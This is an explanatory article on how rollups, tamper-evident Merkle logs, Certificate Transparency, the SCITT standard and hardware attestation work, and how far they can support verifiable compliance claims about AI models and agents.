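# Trusted execution with verifiable settlement for AI compliance attestations

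## How fast private execution is combined with publicly checkable records

In trusted execution with verifiable settlement, one party runs a computation quickly and privately on its own computers, then posts short cryptographic summaries of it to a record that it cannot secretly rewrite. Others can check later claims about the computation against that record. The method developed in blockchain finance, where some exchanges use it to trade at high speed without keeping custody of their customers' money. Researchers and companies have since proposed it for artificial intelligence, to support claims such as "this model passed that safety test before release" or "this data centre ran no undeclared training".

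A compliance attestation is a signed statement of that sort, together with the evidence for it. The operator runs the computers that do the AI work and makes the claim. The verifier, who checks the claim, may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or, under an international agreement, another state. The record between them can be a blockchain or a log kept by someone else, as long as the operator cannot change old entries. The verifier wants more than the operator's word, but the operator does not want to hand over its model, training data or customers' conversations.

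### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes), called a hash. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same hash, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash under the functions now in standard use, so a 32-byte hash can identify a one-terabyte model.

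The signer creates a digital signature for a piece of data with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. This establishes who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes data without revealing it. Suppose a developer plans to test a model on 500 secret questions. It publishes the hash of the question file on Monday, runs the test on Tuesday and shows the file to an auditor on Friday. The auditor hashes the file, compares the result with Monday's value, and so learns whether the developer swapped any questions in between. (If outsiders could guess the data, the developer adds a random number before hashing. Otherwise they could try the candidates one by one.)

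A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. For instance, a customer could prove that a committed bank balance exceeds €10,000 while keeping the balance private. The proofs that blockchains use are also short, and checking one takes far less work than repeating the computation. However, the statement has to be mathematically exact. Programmers write it as a circuit, a fixed set of arithmetic conditions that the hidden data must satisfy.

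In finance, settlement is when money and securities change hands, which happens after two traders agree on a price. Here it means the step that makes a commitment final on a record outside the operator's control, so that the operator can no longer change what it claims.

### From slow ledgers to rollups

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, each one repeating and agreeing on every transaction. This makes the ledger hard to falsify but much too slow for an exchange. *TEX* (Khalil, Gervais and Felley, 2019) described the problem early. Some exchanges already matched buyers with sellers on a private server and settled each trade on a blockchain, but every settlement was expensive, and whoever ran the server could trade ahead of the customers. *TEX* proposed a design that enforced the order sequence the traders supplied and protected a trader's assets even if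 the operator colluded with all the other traders, although the operator could still take the service offline.

The general form of this idea is the rollup, a system that executes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts data about them to it. Tas, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Accountable Safety for Rollups*, give a definition that is useful well beyond finance. Let st be the state of the system, meaning every account's contents at one moment, and let tx be a transaction. The rules of the system are a function δ that turns an old state and a transaction into a new state:

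st₁ = δ(st₀, tx₁), st₂ = δ(st₁, tx₂), and so on.

An invalid transaction does not change the state. The state root is a commitment to the whole state, such as the top hash of a tree built from all account entries. Someone who sees only the root learns almost nothing about the accounts, but the operator cannot later present different accounts under the same root.

The operator posts a series of roots, and outsiders need a reason to believe that each one follows from the last under δ. Rollups provide one in two ways. An optimistic rollup lets a new root stand unless someone recomputes it and submits a fraud proof demonstrating an error. A zero-knowledge rollup attaches a validity proof to each root, showing that valid transactions lead from the old state to the new one, and the main chain rejects any root without such a proof.

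Either way, the data behind the roots has to be obtainable. A root commits the operator to a set of balances, but customers cannot show what the operator owes them without access to those balances. Tas and colleagues describe an attack on the rollup designs of the time in which users who download only summaries of the main chain can accept transactions from blocks whose contents are unavailable. As a remedy, they propose that users sample random pieces of each block. The public record therefore depends on assumptions too, and a rollup is no safer than the chain beneath it.

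Many rollups also depend on a single company to receive and order transactions. *A Practical Rollup Escape Hatch Design* (Gomes Figueira, Derka and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a risk that calls for an escape hatch, which lets users withdraw their assets if that company fails or refuses to serve them.

### The Lighter exchange

Lighter is an exchange for spot trading and perpetual futures (contracts on an asset's price with no expiry date) that runs as a zero-knowledge rollup on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. L2BEAT, a research group that tracks and rates rollups, examined it in detail in L2BEAT's *Exchange risk, and how Lighter escapes it* (2026). The system works like this:

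1. A customer deposits money into a smart contract, a program that runs on Ethereum itself. The contract holds the assets of all customers, and Lighter the company does not.
2. The customer sends orders to Lighter's private servers, which match them in milliseconds. The order book and the internal accounting stay there.
3. Lighter groups transactions into batches. For each batch it posts a new state root to Ethereum, along with a reduced copy of the state: positions, balances and shares in trading pools.
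4. Lighter generates a validity proof for the new root. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of Lighter's Block Circuits*, the circuits hash together the old root, the new root and the block's transaction data, and the proof refers to that combined value. A valid proof for one change of state is therefore useless for another.
5. A contract on Ethereum checks the proof. Only after that can customers withdraw money on the strength of the new state.
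6. A customer whom Lighter ignores can file a request directly on Ethereum. If Lighter leaves it unprocessed for 14 days, anyone may freeze the exchange. Customers then withdraw by proving, on their own machines if they like, that the last accepted root owed them a certain sum.

Lighter executes trades in milliseconds but settles them through state updates that, according to L2BEAT, were just under seven minutes apart on average in October 2026. One gap on 20 October lasted 4 hours 38 minutes. Until the next update, traders have to trust Lighter that a trade happened.

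L2BEAT tested whether outsiders could use Lighter's escape hatch in practice. Its researchers rebuilt the accounts from an archive of posted data that Lighter had published, without using Lighter's servers, and got the same state root as the one on Ethereum. They also checked random accounts against Ethereum's permanent log of deposits. Starting from the rebuilt snapshot, they replayed all of the roughly 5,000 later batches, and their root matched the posted one at every checkpoint. They then compiled the public source code for the contract that checks exit proofs, and the result matched the contract in use byte for byte. They rebuilt the contract that checks ordinary batches to the same standard. L2BEAT said in May 2026 that no other active exchange had an exit path that had been verified end to end.

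Lighter had earlier changed its proof system, and L2BEAT notes that the change left the older data undecodable. Although the data was on a public blockchain as promised, outsiders could not reconstruct account balances from it until Lighter released a full snapshot. They did not have to trust the snapshot, because an altered one would have produced the wrong root, but they did need Lighter to publish it.

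Lighter can still ignore a new order, place its own ahead of a customer's or change the sequence, because the proof covers only how the transactions in a batch were processed, not how they were chosen or ordered. Lighter takes its prices mainly from an outside supplier, Stork, and the contracts do not check Stork's signatures, so a false price can trigger a liquidation even when the proof is valid. The same prices set the value of open positions when customers leave through the escape hatch. The proof system also depends on a one-time setup whose participants had to destroy the secret values they used.

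L2BEAT considers upgrades the largest remaining risk. One group of signers can replace the contracts after a 21-day delay, which would give customers time to leave, but a second group can cut the delay to zero if four of its seven members agree. L2BEAT found that the second group had done this for every upgrade up to October 2026. Since October, two appointed guardians have also been able to halt withdrawals, one for up to 24 hours and the other for up to 72, but neither can block the escape hatch.

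Frequent upgrades also weaken verification. Between 28 September and 23 October 2026, L2BEAT logged five new versions of the contract that checks ordinary batches. L2BEAT could rebuild two of them from public source code, but Lighter had not published the source for the other three, including the newest, when L2BEAT logged them. Without the source, outsiders can see that a proof passed but cannot independently establish which rules it enforces.

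### A design that also hides the trades

Lighter publishes its customers' positions, which many banks would not accept. The Ethereum Foundation's Institutional Privacy Task Force (IPTF) has described a design for such banks that combines a zero-knowledge proof with a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's operator. The design is a pattern for builders to follow, not a running exchange. The task force has since become EthSystems, according to its *Private Crosschain Atomic Swaps (Part 2 of 2)*.

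In IPTF's example, a bank in Frankfurt sells corporate bonds to a bank in Singapore for stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. The TEE creates a pair of keys and publishes a hardware attestation, a report that identifies the software running in the TEE and is signed by a key in the chip. Both banks check this report, including whether the chip maker has revoked the signing key, and then encrypt their orders so that only the TEE can read them. The software decrypts the orders, checks their serial numbers so that nobody can return the system to an earlier state and replay an old order, and then matches the two banks.

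The protocol now locks the bonds and the stablecoins to one-time addresses, with a refund after 24 hours if nothing further happens. The TEE generates a zero-knowledge proof that the orders were valid and that the matching followed the rules. A contract on Ethereum checks the proof. Once it passes, the TEE releases the keys that each bank uses to claim what it bought. If the machine crashes before then, both banks take back what they put in.

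The design relies on the hardware for confidentiality but not for financial correctness. An attacker who breaks into the TEE can read the trades but cannot push through a false settlement, because the contract on Ethereum accepts only a valid proof, regardless of its source. Confidentiality is also limited, since IPTF assumes that the operator may see the orders in plain text and that an agreement between the parties limits what the operator does with them. IPTF also warns that the timing and size of messages can reveal the size of a trade.

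IPTF also describes a variant that uses a TEE without a proof. It runs at close to normal speed but requires trust in the hardware. The overhead of adding a proof is less clear. IPTF gave an overhead of roughly 10 to 50 percent for the combined design, but the later version, EthSystems' *Hybrid TEE + ZK settlement*, omits the figure and says the overhead depends on the implementation. The later version also rates the design's censorship resistance as only middling, because the operator controls which orders enter the TEE and can delay or discard them before they reach the blockchain. Neither the proof nor the chip prevents this, and Lighter's operator has the same power.

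Quantum computers are also a problem for records that have to last for decades. IPTF rates the design's exposure to them as high, because a large quantum computer could break the most common kinds of proof and let someone who stores the encrypted data today read it later. It recommends proofs that rely only on hashes.

### The same parts in AI

AI proposals reuse these components for other kinds of work. The AI agents in the last row below are systems that act on their own through software tools, for example by sending messages or making purchases.

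| Activity | Execution | Commitment | Settlement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on Lighter | Order matching on private servers | Root of all balances and positions, with a validity proof | Ethereum | A contract, for every batch; anyone who replays the public data |
| Model evaluation | A model answers test questions and a program scores the answers | Hashes of the model, the questions, the scoring program and the result | A public log or a blockchain | A regulator, auditor or customer |
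| Training run | Training code processes data for weeks or months | Hashes of the data, code, settings and saved model states | A log outside the developer's control | An auditor who repeats selected stretches of the run |
| A data centre's workloads | All jobs on the chips over a period | Hashes of the declared jobs and of samples of the work | A record in the hands of a regulator or treaty partner | An inspector who compares the declared jobs with the capacity of the chips |
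| An agent's actions | Model calls, tool use, messages and payments | A signed hash of each action, linked to the one before | A log outside the operator's control | A customer, a business partner or an investigator after an incident |

Only the first row contains a proof. Without it, Lighter would still post a root every few minutes, and nobody could alter the old ones. But the company could move a customer's deposit into its own account and post the root of the resulting balances, which would look exactly like a true one. Most AI proposals have this problem because they post a commitment to what the operator says happened. Publishing the hash of an evaluation report fixes the report's contents and shows that it existed by a certain date, but a developer could do both with a made-up report.

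An exchange can do much better partly because its rules are exact enough to write as a circuit, whereas a claim such as "the developer tested the model adequately" is not. The deeper reason is that a balance on Lighter exists only as an entry in the ledger, so a proof about the entries is also a proof about the money. Prices are the exception, since they come from outside the ledger and customers must trust the operator for them. Almost everything in AI resembles the price feed, because it depends on facts about machines and people outside the committed data. No calculation on that data can settle whether the model behind the hash is the one that customers use, or whether a second training run took place in another building.

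The openness of rollups is also hard to carry over to AI compliance. L2BEAT could replay 5,000 batches because Lighter publishes its state, and every trader has a reason to notice a wrong balance. An AI developer will not publish its model or training data, and an evaluation has no counterparty who loses money when the score is wrong. Tas and colleagues describe the sovereign rollup, in which the main chain only orders and stores data and users do all the checking. A log of AI commitments does even less, since it stores only the hashes and the data stays with the operator. The verifier must get access to the data another way, such as by inspecting it under a confidentiality agreement.

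The remedy also differs. If Lighter misses its deadline, a contract lets customers withdraw their money. A regulator who finds a gap in an AI log has nothing to withdraw, so any consequence depends on an authority deciding to act.

Zero-knowledge proofs for AI exist, mostly to prove that a committed model produced a particular output. They bring a single computation close to Lighter's standard, but they don't show whether the committed model is the one in service. AI schemes more commonly use hardware attestation instead of a proof, in which a chip signs a report on the software that the machine loaded. This relies on the chip more than IPTF's design does. If the TEE is broken in IPTF's design, the banks' trades are exposed but the settlement remains valid. In an AI scheme with attestation and no proof, whoever breaks the TEE can also forge the result.

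## How logs and ledgers reveal later changes

An operator that posts a commitment without a proof may have committed to something false, but it cannot later change what it committed to. Suppose a developer logs every safety test it runs on a model, and two years later a regulator asks about one of them. The regulator wants to know that nobody has edited that entry since, and the developer does not want to reveal the others. A tamper-evident log, which exposes later changes to its entries, can meet both needs using little more than hashes.

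### From a chain of hashes to a tree

In the simplest design, a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

eᵢ.prev = H(eᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite entry 41 and every entry after it. An operator that holds the whole log can do this, so others can detect the edit only if someone else has kept a later hash from the original chain. Checking is also slow, because connecting entry 40 to the newest of a million entries requires a verifier to work through nearly all of them.

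A Merkle tree makes checking much faster. Take eight records, r1 to r8. The log software hashes each record to get h1 to h8, hashes those values in pairs, and repeats until a single hash remains, the Merkle root:

```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
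     h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the standard construction. This construction also adds one byte to the front of each record and a different byte to the front of each pair before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an internal hash as a record.

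Suppose the regulator has the root and wants to check r3. The developer hands over r3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The regulator then computes

1. h3 from the record itself,
2. h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4),
3. h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34),
4. root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678).

If the result equals the root the regulator already had, r3 was in the log when the developer published that root, and nobody has altered the record since. This inclusion proof takes up 96 bytes and shows the regulator only hashes of the other seven records.

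Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n records needs about log₂ n hashes, rounded up. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, in a log of 10,000 AI agent actions. A proof for a million records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the regulator noted the root when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The old root was H(h1234 ‖ h56). The developer supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The regulator recomputes the old root from the first two values and the new root, H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)), from all three. If both match, the first six records and their order are the same in both versions. For a log of n records, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, so 21 are enough for a million records.

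Both proofs depend on the verifier having a genuine root. Zhang acknowledges that a person with full control of the machine could alter the stored actions and rebuild the whole tree. The remedy is anchoring, or regularly posting the current root to a record the operator does not control. A rebuilt tree would have a different root from the one already posted.

An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the event took place, as Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*. If several agents post to a blockchain at once, the order of their entries may depend on fees and network delays. The operator also has to specify an exact file format in advance, because two programs can write the same event as different bytes and so produce different hashes.

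### Certificate Transparency

The main precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. If an authority gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

An authority therefore submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits the log to including the certificate. Site owners, or monitoring services on their behalf, watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs do not prevent bad certificates but let people notice them. Browsers have stopped trusting several authorities thanks to the logs, according to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

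Browsers with this policy reject a certificate that lacks enough timestamps, which forces certificate authorities to use the logs. AI has no equivalent of the browser to enforce logging. A model works just as well if its developer never logged a safety test, so a regulator or customer would have to refuse unlogged claims.

The system has also shown that a one-bit error can force a log to close to new entries. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log named Yeti 2022 and computed a root that did not match the signed one. Cert Spotter's author tried flipping each bit in the faulty entry's hash and found that one flipped bit, probably due to a hardware error or a cosmic ray, explained the mismatch. The log's operator had already signed the wrong root, so it could not repair the log and had to close it to new entries. Websites were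 unaffected because browsers ask for timestamps from more than one log. The log operator DigiCert (2023) retired its Nessie2024 log for the same reason.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Only one came from a security compromise, and most came from ordinary problems such as databases that recovered badly or logs that accepted certificates faster than they could add them. In four cases a log signed inconsistent roots, and Ayer links at least three of these to ordinary mistakes, such as using a live log's key for a test log or mishandling a database recovery. A compliance scheme would need to allow for such mistakes, because a regulator can tell from a failed check that something changed but not whether anyone meant to change it.

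### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator could also keep two trees, showing one to the regulator and the other to customers. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency check. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues say it means users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce the need for that trust. A witness is an outside service that stores the last root it received from a log. To get a new root signed, the log operator must supply a consistency proof from the old one, which the witness checks before signing. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but that detecting split views takes a group. Witnesses do not examine the log's entries, so someone else still has to.

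In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a directory of encryption keys with a short piece of code and less than a second of extra delay. Readers require signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs share at least one witness, so the directory can show readers conflicting versions only if some witness signs both. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the three witnesses, which weakens the protection against Geomys itself. An AI developer that supplied one of its own witnesses would create the same problem.

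Readers and monitors also have to rely on some of the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, pointed out that otherwise the log could show each group a completely different tree without anyone noticing. There are still few witnesses. Transparency.dev reported 15 purpose-built witness devices with trusted custodians. Google's TrustFabric team runs other witnesses, which it listed on Transparency.dev as staging services while it prepared one for production.

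### SCITT and signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea from certificates to signed statements in general. Its architecture is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, designed it around software, where a statement might be a test report, a list of components or a release approval. It works as follows:

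1. The issuer, for example an AI developer, writes a statement and signs it. If the content is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer signs a statement containing its hash.
2. A transparency service, which runs the log, checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion. The sample receipt in the standard comes from a log of eight statements and contains three hashes, as in the tree above.
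4. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement. Anyone with the service's public key can check it offline.

The service must also log its registration policy, so auditors can repeat the checks that applied when it accepted an old statement. The standard requires that everyone with access sees the same sequence of statements, but lets each service choose how to ensure this, for example with trusted hardware or a consensus protocol among several computers.

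A registered statement, like a signed one, can still be false. Birkholz and colleagues also note that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise recipients to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This stops a developer from relying on an unlogged report, but the developer can still withhold an unfavorable one.

The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page showed the programming interface specification in the publication queue. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December, and a draft of another had just appeared. The page also listed 39 related drafts. About half were on AI models or agents, including drafts on model refusals, agent payments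 and evaluation criteria fixed before a test. Anyone can submit a draft, so these show interest but don't show that anyone has adopted the proposals.

### Where to post the root

An operator can anchor its log in several places, which differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust.

| Place | Whom the verifier must trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own signed digests | The operator and its signing key | Internal audits, or customers who already trust the operator |
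| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough independent witnesses | Both sides have agreed on the log |
| Timestamping authority | The authority and its signing key | Both sides have agreed on the authority and mainly need to prove a date |
| Permissioned ledger | Enough of the organisations that run it | A closed group needs a shared record and outsiders do not have to check it |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it | The parties share no institution that they all trust |

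Amazon's cloud service is an example of the first option. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes how the service records activity in a customer's account and issues a signed digest every hour. Each digest contains the hash of every log file from that hour and the signature of the previous digest. A company can use the digests to check whether its own staff deleted a log file. They would be much less useful in a dispute with Amazon, because Amazon writes both the logs and the digests. An AI developer's own digests have the same weakness unless the regulator collects them as the developer issues them.

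A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time. This is cheap, and the authority never needs to see the document. A permissioned ledger is a blockchain on which only approved organisations may write or validate entries. Several hospitals could use one to record how they deploy a diagnostic model. No single hospital could secretly change the history, but an outsider would have to trust that the hospitals had not colluded to change it.

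Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) conclude in *Agent Flight Recorder* that a hash chain on write-once storage is sufficient for internal audits. They say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for two organisations with an agreed auditor. They recommend a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger for public involvement in AI governance, likewise requires only a signed internal log, with occasional anchoring elsewhere if appropriate.

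*Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, argues that a blockchain is strictly necessary when a powerful insider controls all the central infrastructure, because the insider could delay or omit entries before they reach an ordinary log. This is a good reason to keep the record out of the insider's control, but a log run by another organisation and checked by witnesses would be enough for that. A blockchain also cannot recover an entry that the insider never posts. The paper's system avoids this problem partly by running its decision rules on the blockchain, which is impractical for a large AI model.

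For most AI compliance claims, a regulator already exists, and the developer has to deal with it even without trusting it. The regulator can receive the roots itself or name a log. The case for a public blockchain is stronger between rival states, or between companies in different countries whose agents have harmed each other's business.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues also built a working recorder for AI agents. It intercepts each tool call and stores what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources the agent had read, the code versions and any agent that had delegated the task. It omits the model's private reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

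The records pass through three layers. The first is a hash chain. The second collects events into batches, or epochs, and builds a Merkle tree over each one. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, the recorder computes an epoch root

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and uses 32 zero bytes in place of the missing earlier root for the first epoch. The third layer posts Rₜ to a public blockchain with a pointer to the previous epoch. If the operator deletes an entire epoch, the next pointer leads nowhere. No event content goes on the blockchain.

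The team generated artificial workloads of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agent actions and ran each 30 times for the speed tests, adding one part of the system at a time. They also replayed 38 actions from five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. For the tampering tests, they edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. They also created forks, second histories that branch off from the original.

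| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured records | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

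The complete system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging accounts for 20 microseconds and 272 bytes of that, so the rest of the system adds roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1 percent of events take about 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch, though it could do this in the background. On the real coding runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

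The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event because no later event stored its hash. The Merkle trees detected those changes. A fork is internally consistent, so only a comparison with the anchored roots exposed it. The full system raised no false alarms. These results follow largely from how hashes work, and the experiment mainly confirms that the code does what the design requires. The team did not test the recorder against cheaper ways of anchoring, such as a timestamping authority.

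Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 events would cost $2.30 on a rollup, or $6,885 directly on Ethereum. These estimates use the average computation per anchor, measured over 100 transactions on a test network, and assume an Ether price of $2,500 and typical fees. Shorter epochs cost more but leave an intruder less time to alter events before the next anchor. At one event per second, epochs of 10 events would leave a gap of 10 seconds and cost $22.95 on the rollup, while epochs of 1,000 would leave about 17 minutes and cost 23 cents.

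Bindschaedler and colleagues compare their design to a rollup, but they say it commits only to the integrity of events (that nobody has altered them), not to the correctness of what happened. The design has no counterpart to Lighter's validity proof. If an agent's software records a human approval that no human gave, the recorder will anchor it as firmly as a real one. The recorder also cannot detect an action that never reaches it.

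A fast recorder can also lose events if the machine crashes before saving them to disk. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how much waiting for the disk slows a program that checks AI requests against a policy and issues signed receipts for its decisions. When the program replied before the data was safely on disk, it had a median delay of 142 microseconds and handled about 27,000 requests per second. When it waited for the disk each time, the delay rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 240 per second. Each receipt shows whether the program waited, so a customer can tell whether the operator promised that the record would survive a crash.

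### When the underlying records are missing

As with a rollup, verifiers need access to the data behind the roots, a requirement known as data availability. If the operator deletes a test report, verifiers cannot learn what it contained from the root on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave data availability to a separate agreement between the operator and its business partners or regulator.

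IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation task force that designed the private bond trade, has a pattern for such an arrangement. A dealer sells a bond to an asset manager, and the operator writes the details to an encrypted log outside the blockchain, with copies in several regions. The operator posts a commitment to each trade and, every hour, a Merkle root for the batch. Each record has its own key, which a group of authorities protects jointly so that none can open the record alone. When the financial supervisor needs to see the trade, it receives a key that opens only that record and expires after 24 hours, and the blockchain logs the disclosure. An auditor can later compare the encrypted log with the hourly roots to check that nobody rewrote the log.

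The design keeps trades private and shows when someone uses a key, but it depends on the operator to preserve the encrypted files. IPTF warns that the blockchain cannot restore those files if they are lost. The hashes can expose a rewritten record, but recovering the original requires an older copy. If enough of the authorities conspire, they can also read records outside the official process.

Withholding is harder to deal with than loss because the two can look the same to an outsider. Valsorda's directory publishes only hashes of encryption keys and stores the keys separately. Valsorda notes that if the directory lost a key, people monitoring it could not tell this apart from a refusal to reveal a malicious key. Similarly, if an AI developer could not produce the report behind an anchored hash, a regulator could not tell whether the developer had lost the report or was withholding it.

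Public logs also have availability problems. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, announced that it would shut down its older type of log on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). DigiCert had to postpone the closure of some old logs in June 2026 because its limits on download speed had not left monitors enough time to copy them (Roos, 2026, *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*).

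IPTF recommends giving users copies of their encrypted records, since without copies users cannot even check that the log contains those records. Customers of an AI company could likewise keep copies of the records of their own requests. No customer holds internal test reports or training data, so a regulator would have to arrange for copies of those before any dispute begins.

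## How processors attest to the software they run

An operator that controls the program writing to a log can put anything in the log. Hardware attestation gives the verifier separate evidence of which program the machine loaded, as long as the operator cannot extract the chip's signing key.

Meta uses this method in Private Processing, a service that lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest wording. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, but the models run on Meta's servers. The user's phone therefore checks an attestation from the server before it sends any messages. Meta is the operator, and the phone is the verifier on the user's behalf.

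### Confidential virtual machines

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor creates them and divides the server's memory among them, so whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read everything inside them.

A confidential virtual machine blocks that access. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and hardware checks prevent the hypervisor from altering or rearranging the contents. The operator can still switch the machine off or disconnect it from the network.

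AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual computer with its own operating system, whereas Intel's older SGX protects a single program. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the older designs needed specially written software, while a confidential virtual machine can run ordinary applications. This makes confidential virtual machines practical for AI, which depends on a large amount of existing software, but the verifier must account for much more code.

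### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's general vocabulary for attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares this evidence with the measurements it expects, called reference values, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the reference values.

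One party can fill several roles. In Private Processing, the confidential virtual machine and the chip it runs on form the attester, and the phone is both verifier and relying party. AMD is the endorser, and Meta provides the reference values by publishing hashes of its software.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the exchange:

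1. Each AMD processor has a unique secret fused into it. The chip combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) to produce a signing key. Different firmware versions produce different keys, so a signature also identifies the chip's patch level.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents, including the core of the operating system, the start-up program and the start-up options. This hash is the measurement. The start-up program then checks the main file system against a hash that it carries, and software in that file system checks the applications. This is called measured boot.
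3. The phone opens a connection and sends a fresh random number, or nonce.
4. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and requests a report from the chip. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings. It also contains a hash of the new public key and a hash of a bundle of supporting evidence, which includes the nonce.
5. The phone checks the chip's signature through a chain of certificates. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of the individual chip. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root key built in.
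6. The phone confirms that the nonce and public key match, that the firmware is recent enough and that Meta has logged the measured software.
7. If every check passes, the phone sends its request in encrypted form, and only that virtual machine can decrypt it. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection.

In short, the chip with signing key K produces

report = Sign_K(measurement, versions, settings, H(public key), H(bundle))

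The nonce stops anyone from presenting an old report as a new one. The public key ties the report to the connection. Birkholz and colleagues warn in RFC 9334 that without a secure link like this, a verifier could accept evidence from a different, more trustworthy machine.

Other systems build up the measurement gradually. Intel's TDX has registers that add each new stage of software to a running hash:

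Rₙ = H(Rₙ₋₁ ‖ H(stageₙ))

The register works like a hash chain in a log. Software that loads later can add to it but cannot remove what is already there.

A regulator could have a specialist verifier check the evidence. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the operator sends its evidence to the verifier and shows the result to anyone who needs it. In the background-check model, the regulator receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. Either way, the regulator has to trust the verifier, which may be the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA, for example, runs a verification service for its GPUs.

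### Bringing a GPU inside the boundary

Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. If only the main processor is protected, the model and the user's data are exposed as soon as they reach the GPU.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. The GPU can have its own isolation, encryption and attestation, or the system can attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's TEE as an extension. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs use the first approach. Each of these GPUs has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

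In Private Processing, the GPU first checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, then measures the firmware and its own state. The virtual machine obtains a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If the values do not match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, it sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. The GPU also locks its debugging interfaces.

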